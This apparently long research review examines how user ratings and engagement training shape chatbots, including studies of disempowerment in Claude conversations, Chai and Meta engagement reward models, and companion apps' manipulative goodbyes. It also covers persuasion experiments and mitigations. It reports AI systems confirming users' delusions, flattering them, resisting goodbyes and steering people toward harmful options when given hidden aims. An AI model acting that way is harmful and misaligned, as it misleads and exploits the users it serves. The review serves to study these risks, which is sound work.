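The GPT-4o episode is a single case, and OpenAI hasn't published the conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic has come closer to showing which conversations people approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025, without anyone reading them.

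The study measures *disempowerment potential*. It defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs about reality less accurate, their value judgements less authentically their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the study mostly assesses whether a conversation could have had such an effect. Reality distortion potential is mild if Claude lets a minor factual error pass, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. The other two kinds concern people who hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or who have it make decisions and write messages that express what they value.

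Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

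Claude most often endorsed suspicions the user already had, usually about someone else's thoughts or motives, and rarely invented the falsehoods itself. In one group of conversations, people took glitches and coincidences as proof of surveillance, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the story grew. This pattern is closer to the sycophancy that Williams and colleagues produced in their therapy and politics settings than to the deception in their booking setting.

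Sharma and colleagues studied how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern also held within each subject area, so it doesn't just reflect higher ratings for chats about relationships than for chats about code.

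When the text of a conversation showed that a user had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, ratings were still above average. Ratings were well below average when the text showed that users had acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs. In the main sample, for example, some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

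The method itself produces part of this contrast, because the classifier recognises a misguided action largely by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs isn't circular in this way, and it is more troubling. A person whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy has no reason to complain about it, so ratings are least informative when the distortion has been most effective. Regret can appear in the log, but only if the person returns to the same conversation.

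On average, thumbs ratings from real users give no warning of this kind of harm, and they slightly favour the conversations that risk it. This was an assumption in the simulated experiments. The ratings don't prove that people like being misled. Sharma and colleagues couldn't compare each conversation with a more careful version of it, and each thumb applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have been approving of Claude's patience or prose. They also didn't train a model on these ratings to see whether it became worse.

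Companies rarely train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the team also tested a *preference model*, a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and picked the answer that the preference model scored highest. Picking from more answers would select disempowering replies more often if the model scored them above other replies, and less often if it scored them below.

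The replies became neither much more nor much less disempowering. The preference model therefore did better than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't consistently favor less disempowering replies either. A chatbot trained on it would keep whatever tendency it already had. The prompts were artificial, and the language model that graded the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, which could hide a small effect.

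### The limits of transcripts

The rate of 0.076 per cent is less precise than it looks. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time. But the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. When the true rate is below one in a thousand, a few mistaken labels per ten thousand conversations can change the estimate substantially. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates.

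Potential for harm also doesn't mean that harm occurred. Someone who asks for the exact wording of a difficult email may be delegating a choice that matters to them, or may just dislike writing emails. The team found textual signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of a misguided action in 0.018 per cent. They consider these lower bounds, because most people who act on a chatbot's advice never report back and some never realise that they were misled. A single transcript can't show what the person believed a month earlier, or whether a friend would have told them the same thing.

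For similar reasons, the study can't establish whether the problem is getting worse. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. The rise was too gradual for the release to explain all of it. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or those who gave ratings to complain about simple errors may have stopped once the errors became rare.

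### Would people notice?

The thumbs data don't show whether people failed to notice what the chatbot was doing or noticed and didn't mind. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about this question. Each participant read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with two replies. One reply contained a manipulative pattern, but the interviewers didn't reveal this. They asked whether anything felt manipulative and which reply the participant preferred.

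| Pattern in the reply | Participants who noticed it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Simulated emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Product recommendations nobody asked for | 31 |
| Pretending to be a licensed professional | 29 |
| Padding that prolongs the conversation | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Material from undisclosed sources | 15 |

Participants noticed manipulation that broke an obvious rule or got in their way, but they often missed flattery and padding because they took them for normal chatbot behaviour. In 18.4 per cent of the cases where they recognised the manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative reply. For flattery, the figure was about a third. One participant said the flattering reply was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

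The paper's totals are inconsistent. It reports that participants recognised the pattern in 82.9 per cent of cases, but also that they recognised an average of about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or 68 per cent. The higher figure may include people who saw the problem only after the interviewer described it. The sample is also small and young, with many computing and design students, so the ranking of the patterns is more useful than the exact rates.

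Ratings could miss flattery even if many users object to it. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that half of users notice the flattery and a third of those like it anyway. Only a third of all users would then object, and if the rest found the flattering reply even slightly more pleasant, it would win a vote by two to one. Training on ratings would then keep subtle manipulation like this while removing cruder kinds, such as pretending to be a doctor, that would easily lose the same vote.

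Ratings from real users are probably a weaker check than these interviews, because participants could compare two replies, whereas a chatbot's users normally see one. In one scenario, a chatbot congratulated someone on giving up their medication. A participant found this heart-warming until she compared it with the more cautious reply and began to wonder whether stopping was a mistake.

The complaints about HH's flattery, which began within days, don't necessarily contradict this, because HH was extreme. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". The complaints also came from ChatGPT's most vocal users in public, after the people in the A/B test had approved of the same model. A milder version might have passed the test without drawing public complaints.

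### Training chatbots to keep people talking

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their chatbots mainly as assistants. The companies behind *companion apps*, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, depend more directly on users wanting to stay. One of them, Chai, described early on how it used its logs to keep users engaged. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, which they had fine-tuned on novels and other literature.

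They then trained a small reward model on up to 24 million logged replies. In its simplest form, each reply got the label y = 1 if the user wrote anything afterwards and y = 0 if the conversation ended there, and the reward model learned to estimate

R = P(y = 1 | the reply and the conversation so far).

For each user message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies and the app showed the one with the highest R. The chatbot's own parameters never changed, so the engagement training applied only to the part that chose among the replies.

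Chai also tried a second label, setting y = 1 when the user hadn't pressed the button that asks for a different reply. The company randomly assigned new users to a chatbot with one of three reward models or no reward model, and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
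| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training for longer conversations lengthened them, and because the assignment was random, the reward model must have caused the difference. More surprisingly, training to avoid replies that people wanted to replace (second row) barely lengthened conversations but did twice as much to bring people back as training for length did. This fits the model of impulse and considered choice described earlier, in which people may stay for one more message without gaining anything that would make them return.

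Adding logged data also lengthened Chai's conversations more than enlarging the reward model did. Ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added 5. The models are tiny by current standards, and the paper is visibly a draft, with an X in place of some figures. Its main gap is that nobody examined which replies the reward model favoured, so people may have talked for longer because the stories got better or because the characters got clingier.

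Meta has since described a much larger effort in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve engagement. Of the eight versions that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025, seven increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in a measure of how widely people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in a measure of how deeply they used them.

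Users' reactions played a secondary part in this. The team trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes, tap a heart or a thumb, or write feedback, but found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. In the end, they used only two of the predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to select replies for the chatbot to imitate. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The gains therefore can't be credited to the logs alone. They also coincided with other improvements. For example, the rate at which characters followed their instructions rose from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent, and characters are more fun to talk to when they stay in character.

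Meta is also working on predicting engagement without a live test. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, 2026) describes a method that uses a classifier trained to predict engagement to score a new model's replies to a fixed set of conversations, then converts those scores into a forecast of the A/B test result. Li checked the method on 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the method was final. None of the forecasts pointed in the wrong direction, while the classifier's raw scores did so 31 times. Predicting how people react to single replies is evidently not enough to predict how they react to a whole chatbot.

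A reliable forecast would let a company compare many more model versions than it could test on users. That would spare people some bad ones, but it would also strengthen selection for engagement. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, stronger selection brought out strategies that nobody had trained for.

### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot before they close the app, which gives it a last chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded to these goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the replies were emotionally manipulative.

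| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4 per cent without Flourish, a mental wellbeing app. De Freitas and colleagues then measured how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines based on the audit, and participants could then leave or continue. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

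| Answer to the goodbye | Further messages sent (average) | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs you by the arm" and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 70 |

All five lines kept people talking for longer, but not by making the conversation more enjoyable. The hint made people curious, and the others mostly provoked irritation or a polite explanation. Of 250 people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The hint is the most worrying of the five for users, because it kept people talking longest and put them off the app no more than an ordinary farewell did.

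These results show a flaw in the labels that Chai and Meta used. Chai's simplest label counted a reply as a success if the user wrote anything afterwards, and Meta's classifier predicted whether the user would write within ten minutes. One participant answered the line about grabbing an arm with "Are you threatening me?", so that line would count as a success under both. If a log contains such farewells, a reward model trained on these labels will probably learn to score them highly.

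The audit can't show whether that is how the apps came to behave this way, because it recorded what the chatbots wrote without access to their training. Irvine and colleagues document the use of engagement data by only one app in the table, Chai. It had the lowest rate of the five commercial companions, although it may have changed its methods by 2025. Flourish differs from the others in its purpose and business model as well as in its farewells, so comparing it with them can't isolate the effect of training.

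Chatbots may resist goodbyes for simpler reasons than engagement training. A company can write a clingy personality into the system prompt. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a character may object to a goodbye because its author made it jealous. If a model was trained on a lot of fiction, its data will also include many partings in which one character begs another to stay. De Freitas and colleagues reproduced the effect without engagement training by writing the chatbot's last line in advance.

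The evidence from companion apps doesn't yet show whether selecting replies for engagement leads to manipulative farewells. Irvine and colleagues showed that this selection makes people talk for longer, but not how. De Freitas and colleagues found that chatbots use manipulative farewells, which also prolong conversations, but their study didn't establish where the farewells came from. Chai's 2023 experiment could have tested for a link, because it ran the same chatbot with and without the reward model. Someone would only have had to count how often each version answered a goodbye manipulatively.

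## Is a model that predicts human weaknesses dangerous in itself?

Chai's reward model only estimated whether a user would write back. It influenced people because the company used its estimates to choose what the chatbot sent. Similarly, a model that predicts which customers will fall for false urgency could help a bank warn them or help a fraudster find them.

Separating a model's knowledge, ability and tendency helps in judging the danger. *Knowledge* is what the model has learned about what moves people. *Ability* is how much it can change their beliefs or behaviour when asked to. *Tendency* is how often it tries to do so without being asked. A model can have one without the others. For example, Adobe's smaller tweet model predicted likes better than GPT-4o but wrote much worse tweets, so it had knowledge without much ability.

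### The case for systems that know little about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system's knowledge of people is a risk even when its designers mean well. They discuss future systems with general intelligence, and they use *human model* for anything such a system learns about how people judge or behave, which would include a predictor of clicks or approval.

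Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI system that designs a city's transit network. Experts check the design before anyone builds it, which is useful because designs that look good to experts usually are good. But a system that has learned what experts approve of can also produce designs that look better than they are. Suppose 20 per cent of its designs are good and experts approve 90 per cent of those. If they also approve 10 per cent of the bad ones, then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69 per cent of approved designs are good. If the system's knowledge of the experts gets 60 per cent of the bad designs approved, the figure falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) = 27 per cent. They compare this to pupils who study past exam papers instead of the subject, so that their marks become a worse and worse measure of what they know.

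They also worry about mistakes in building a system. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that understands people into one that manipulates them. X's feed, for example, subtracts points for posts that are likely to make a user block the author. If it added points instead, the same predictions would put the most infuriating posts at the top.

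*Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that avoiding such knowledge is hard. A transit network is for people, so a system can hardly design one without learning something about them. People also struggle to specify exactly what they want, so developers have systems learn it from human judgements.

Safety is also an argument for letting AI systems model people. A chatbot has to recognise a delusion or a growing dependence to avoid feeding it. Human oversight also teaches a system about its overseers, because every correction shows what they notice and object to, so a strict ban on such knowledge would rule out oversight, which is a useful safeguard. Protecting vulnerable users and exploiting them probably take much the same skill, since larger models were better at both in the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, though in different settings.

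The case for keeping a model ignorant about people is strongest for specialised systems. A model that proves theorems, for example, doesn't need anyone's shopping history. Chatbots already learn about people from the human writing in their pretraining data, but their developers can still decide whether to add detailed records of how individuals respond, and who may use the resulting model.

### Testing messages on simulated people

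Someone who wants to manipulate people doesn't need a model with any tendency to do it. An operator can have a language model write thousands of messages, try each one on a simulated audience, and send the winner. In symbols, the operator looks for the message m with the highest value of

(1/n) Σᵢ f(m, xᵢ),

where f(m, xᵢ) is the simulator's prediction of how person i, with characteristics xᵢ, would respond, and n is the number of simulated people. Unlike an A/B test, this exposes nobody to the rejected messages. That spares people some bad messages, but it also means that nobody can complain about them.

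Some simulators learn directly from interaction logs. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions from 3,526 customers who had agreed to the data collection. A model had to predict each shopper's next action, such as clicking a particular link or leaving, from everything the shopper had seen and done so far.

| Model | Correct next action | Score for predicting purchases (F1) |
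|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, only a prompt | 4.25% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, only a prompt | 11.86% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the log | 16.67% | 26.9% |
| The same, with a written reason for each action | 17.26% | 33.9% |

Training on the log made the small model nearly four times as accurate, and more accurate than a much larger one. But it is still wrong five times out of six, so as a simulator it will soon be on a different web page from the real shopper. Purchase predictions are scored by F1, which combines how many purchases a model catches with how many of its predicted purchases are real. About 14 per cent of the sessions ended in a purchase, so a model that always predicted one would score about 24 per cent. The best result is only moderately higher.

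Matching people one action at a time can also produce unrealistic sessions. Suppose that a shopper has a 10 per cent chance of clicking on something on each page and otherwise scrolls on. A simulator that always picks the likeliest action will be right 90 per cent of the time and never click on anything. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, therefore trained a simulator at Alibaba to match whole sessions. It sees screenshots of the shop's pages, keeps notes on what the shopper seems to want, and loses points for

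Σₐ |N(a) − N*(a)| / (N*(a) + 0.1),

where N(a) is how often action a occurs in the simulated session and N*(a) how often it occurred in the real one. If the real shopper clicked four times and bought one thing, a simulation with eight clicks and no purchase loses 4/4.1 + 1/1.1 = 1.9 points. The simulator also earns points for choosing similar products, so clicking on boots when the person chose sandals gets partial credit. Tang and colleagues report that it behaved more like real shoppers than earlier simulators did.

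Others simulate people's answers instead of their clicks. A *digital twin* is a language model that uses a person's past answers to predict their answers to new questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, to imitate what a firm could do with customer records it already has. Their best version answered 78.8 per cent of the new questions correctly, and its answers correlated at 0.59 with the real ones.

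Such figures can overstate a twin's accuracy, depending on how they are calculated. Most people prefer chocolate to liver, so a twin that predicts this for everyone will match each person's pattern of likes quite well without showing who likes liver more than others do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured how well twins distinguish one person from another, which matters more to someone choosing whom to target. The correlation was about as weak as the one between height and intelligence.

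The best-known general simulator is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and also worked on tasks it hadn't been trained on. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that such accuracy makes Centaur a theory of how people think, but an operator testing messages would care only about the predictions.

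All these tests measure how well a simulator predicts what people do or say. But a simulator used to test messages has to predict uplift, which is how much more one message would move people than another. Shen and colleagues came closest to testing this, and found that predictions of belief change were only moderately accurate.

### What heavy search does to an imperfect simulator

A simulator's score for a message is the real effect plus an error. The more messages an operator tests, the more likely the top score is to include a large error. Suppose the real effects of messages have a standard deviation of 1 point, the scores correlate with them at 0.45, and effects and errors both follow bell curves. The table shows what the operator can expect from the top-scoring message, compared with an average one.

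| Messages tested | Predicted advantage (points) | Real advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.8 | 2.2 |

The predictions become far too optimistic, but the winning message keeps getting better, so even a poor simulator is useful to the operator. This changes if the simulator makes a few very large errors. Suppose one message in a thousand contains a phrase that the simulator overrates by 20 points but that does not persuade real people. The chance of including such a message is 1 per cent in a set of 10 and 63 per cent in a set of 1,000, and if one is included, it will almost certainly win. More search then makes the real result worse, as too much training did with Meta's ad writer.

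Such errors don't reliably protect people, because the operator can stop the search early or test a shortlist on a real audience. Even a light search can work, as it did with the reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Live tests also record how people respond to the messages the simulator got wrong, so a company with a large audience can correct its simulator in a way an outsider can't.

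### With and without instructions to manipulate

Chatbots can also manipulate people to some extent without a simulator or special training. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consider imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

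One version of the chatbot tried to help. A second had a hidden aim, with 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulative tactics from psychology.

| | Helpful | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
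| Moved towards a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the good option, money | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the good option, emotional problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for the first two figures in the top row, but the gap is large either way. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference, so giving GPT-4o the aim was enough. Most participants called the manipulative versions helpful. But they weren't spending their own money, and the products had no brands or reputations to check. All three versions had the participant's personality scores, so the trial can't show whether having them helped.

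*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports Google DeepMind's experiments with 10,101 people, which used small real incentives. The experiments compared two versions of Gemini 3 Pro. The first was instructed to use manipulative tactics, while the second was given only a hidden goal and a warning not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies contained at least one tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second's, yet the two were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and disparaging other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone. Even so, the tactics were a poor guide to ability, like the warning signs that Shen and colleagues tested.

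The 8.8 per cent figure shows some tendency to manipulate, but only in a model that already had something to promote. *Emergent Persuasion* tested whether models argue for a claim when nobody has given them a goal. In each test, a simulated user rejected one of 600 claims, some harmless and some dangerous, and another language model judged whether the chatbot's answer tried to change the user's mind. The researchers first tried *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern, such as one associated with flattery or malice, to the model's internal activity while it writes. This had no consistent effect. They then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless topics.

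| Kind of claim | Attempts to persuade before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

A simple explanation for the increases is that every training example answered a claim with a one-sided argument, so the model learned to do that with any claim. It would not have needed to learn anything about anyone's weaknesses. The study covers only one small model, and larger models with more safety training may behave differently.

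### Against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on AI's ability to persuade comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with either a human or a leading AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

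The randomly chosen members of the public could win a bonus of up to £10, and the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000 if they did well. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
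| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

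The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, margin of error about 1.7). The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

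The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write, and there is little sign that it had found a special weakness in its listeners. But speed doesn't explain all of its ability, because the slowed version still matched some of the best debaters in the world.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

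### Outside the laboratory

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that persuading a willing listener is easier than getting someone's attention or changing their mind for good. He cites an estimate that chatbots would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, a saving that is useful but not revolutionary.

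A rough calculation shows how much attention matters. If a campaign invites a million people to chat with its AI, 1 per cent accept, and 1.9 points of the effect remain after some months, average opinion among the million will have moved by about 0.02 points. A company whose chatbot a million people already use every day wouldn't have to recruit them, but it would still have to get them talking about the issue.

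Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) makes a broader objection in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. If persuasion includes building relationships and holding the attention of crowds, Linch's best guess is that AI lies between the median person and the median professional. The experiments used narrow, artificial tasks, and giving away part of a £1 bonus may be a poor guide to larger donations. If AI were better than professionals at this broader kind of persuasion, we would also expect to see more of its effects in the world.

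This last point deserves some weight, but successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect. Linch also suggests that experiments may understate what AI can do because ethical researchers don't let it lie freely. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted arguments by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Some posts used invented identities, including that of a rape victim. The accounts reached about the 98th percentile of the forum's users, while the same model reached about the 78th in an OpenAI test where contractors rated written arguments. The two tests measured different things, so the gap doesn't show how much the lies helped.

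Both critics are right that a lead of a few points in a paid conversation doesn't amount to control over public opinion. Their objections apply less to someone who confides in a chatbot every evening, because that person already gives it attention and returns before the effect has faded. None of these experiments tested such a relationship.

### What interaction logs contribute

Models seem to get little of their ability to win arguments from interaction logs. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted commercial models to provide information and did no training of their own. Models can learn the facts in pretraining, and personalisation had added little in the earlier British experiments. User feedback may have made the replies clearer or more agreeable, and the models' developers don't disclose enough to rule this out.

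Logs contribute more to knowledge, as they did with Amazon's shoppers, and to holding people's attention, which Simon considers the real bottleneck.

Interaction logs could do more to make models persuasive if a chatbot company asked a random sample of users for their opinions before and after a conversation. The company would then have the kind of data that made models more persuasive in the earlier British experiments, from far more people than researchers could afford to pay.

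## Which changes to data and training reduce the risk?

### Signals other than engagement

The most drastic change to the data is to ignore engagement and show posts in chronological order. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over the next three months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents this and similar evidence, collected at a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. On Facebook, the chronological feed also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent, probably because the ranked feed had used quality scores as well as engagement.

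KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones a false choice. A platform can keep its engagement predictions and add other terms to the weighted sum:

score = Σ wₐ × P(a) + v × Q + s × P(the user would call the post worth their time),

where Q is a quality score that doesn't depend on the viewer, and v and s are weights that the company chooses.

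Using quality scores in ranking seems to reduce use at first but increase it later. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed several quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, they viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. These cases became public through interviews and leaks, so they may not be typical.

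Platforms can ask users directly what they think of individual posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such survey answers, although KGI describes the practice as "far from pervasive". A model has to predict the answers of users who don't respond, and one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and real answers. Even so, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent in a 15-day test.

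Explicit feedback is a safeguard only if the question asks about something other than use of the platform. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta survey that asks people how likely they are to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw. Across 63,708 answers from 18 countries, this question predicted next-day return better than engagement or a "worth your time" question did. Using it in ranking raised retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day A/B test. But a system that learns from this survey is still rewarded for making people want to return, as it would be if it learned from return visits.

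Few people use settings that let them control their feeds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Meta document on hiding the number of likes. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72 per cent did, but when it was on by default, 35 per cent left it on.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test of alternative rankings. It used a browser extension to test five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the normal feeds, and the other participants each got one of the new rankings. Two of these promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of the two also demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources. The last two replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or that both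 parties would probably value.

| Outcome, all five rankings combined | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of experience, as users reported it | −0.038 standard deviations |

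The increase on X suggests that its feed wasn't maximising time spent, so a healthier ranking may not always reduce use of a platform. The effect on hostility is tiny and less certain. Hostility was one of ten main outcomes and the change was only just statistically significant, though all five rankings moved it in the same direction. People also liked their feeds slightly less, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that demoted insults reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without clearly worsening people's experience. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform made such changes itself, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and gave people who write posts no reason to change what they write.

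### Asking again later

A rating given straight after a conversation reflects what the user expects to happen. A chatbot can raise it by improving the outcome or by raising expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating after the user, or a simulated user, has seen the outcome. For a given purchase, the two ratings measure

now: Σ b(s) × U(s), later: Σ P(s) × U(s),

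where s is a possible outcome, U(s) is its value to the user, b(s) is how likely the user thinks it is after talking to the chatbot, and P(s) is how likely it is according to a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation. Suppose a television lacks the 8K resolution a buyer needs, and U is 1 for a suitable set and −1 for an unsuitable one. If the chatbot makes the buyer 90 per cent sure that the set has 8K, the purchase is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 now and −1 later. Talking can change b but not P, so a chatbot trained on the later rating gains nothing by exaggerating.

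Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping assistant from Llama 3 8B, using a larger language model to play the customers. One version learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome. Then 200 real people each used one of the two versions to choose among products whose features they couldn't see.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
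|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. A company that measured satisfaction at the end of each chat would judge the two assistants equally good, although one was misleading customers.

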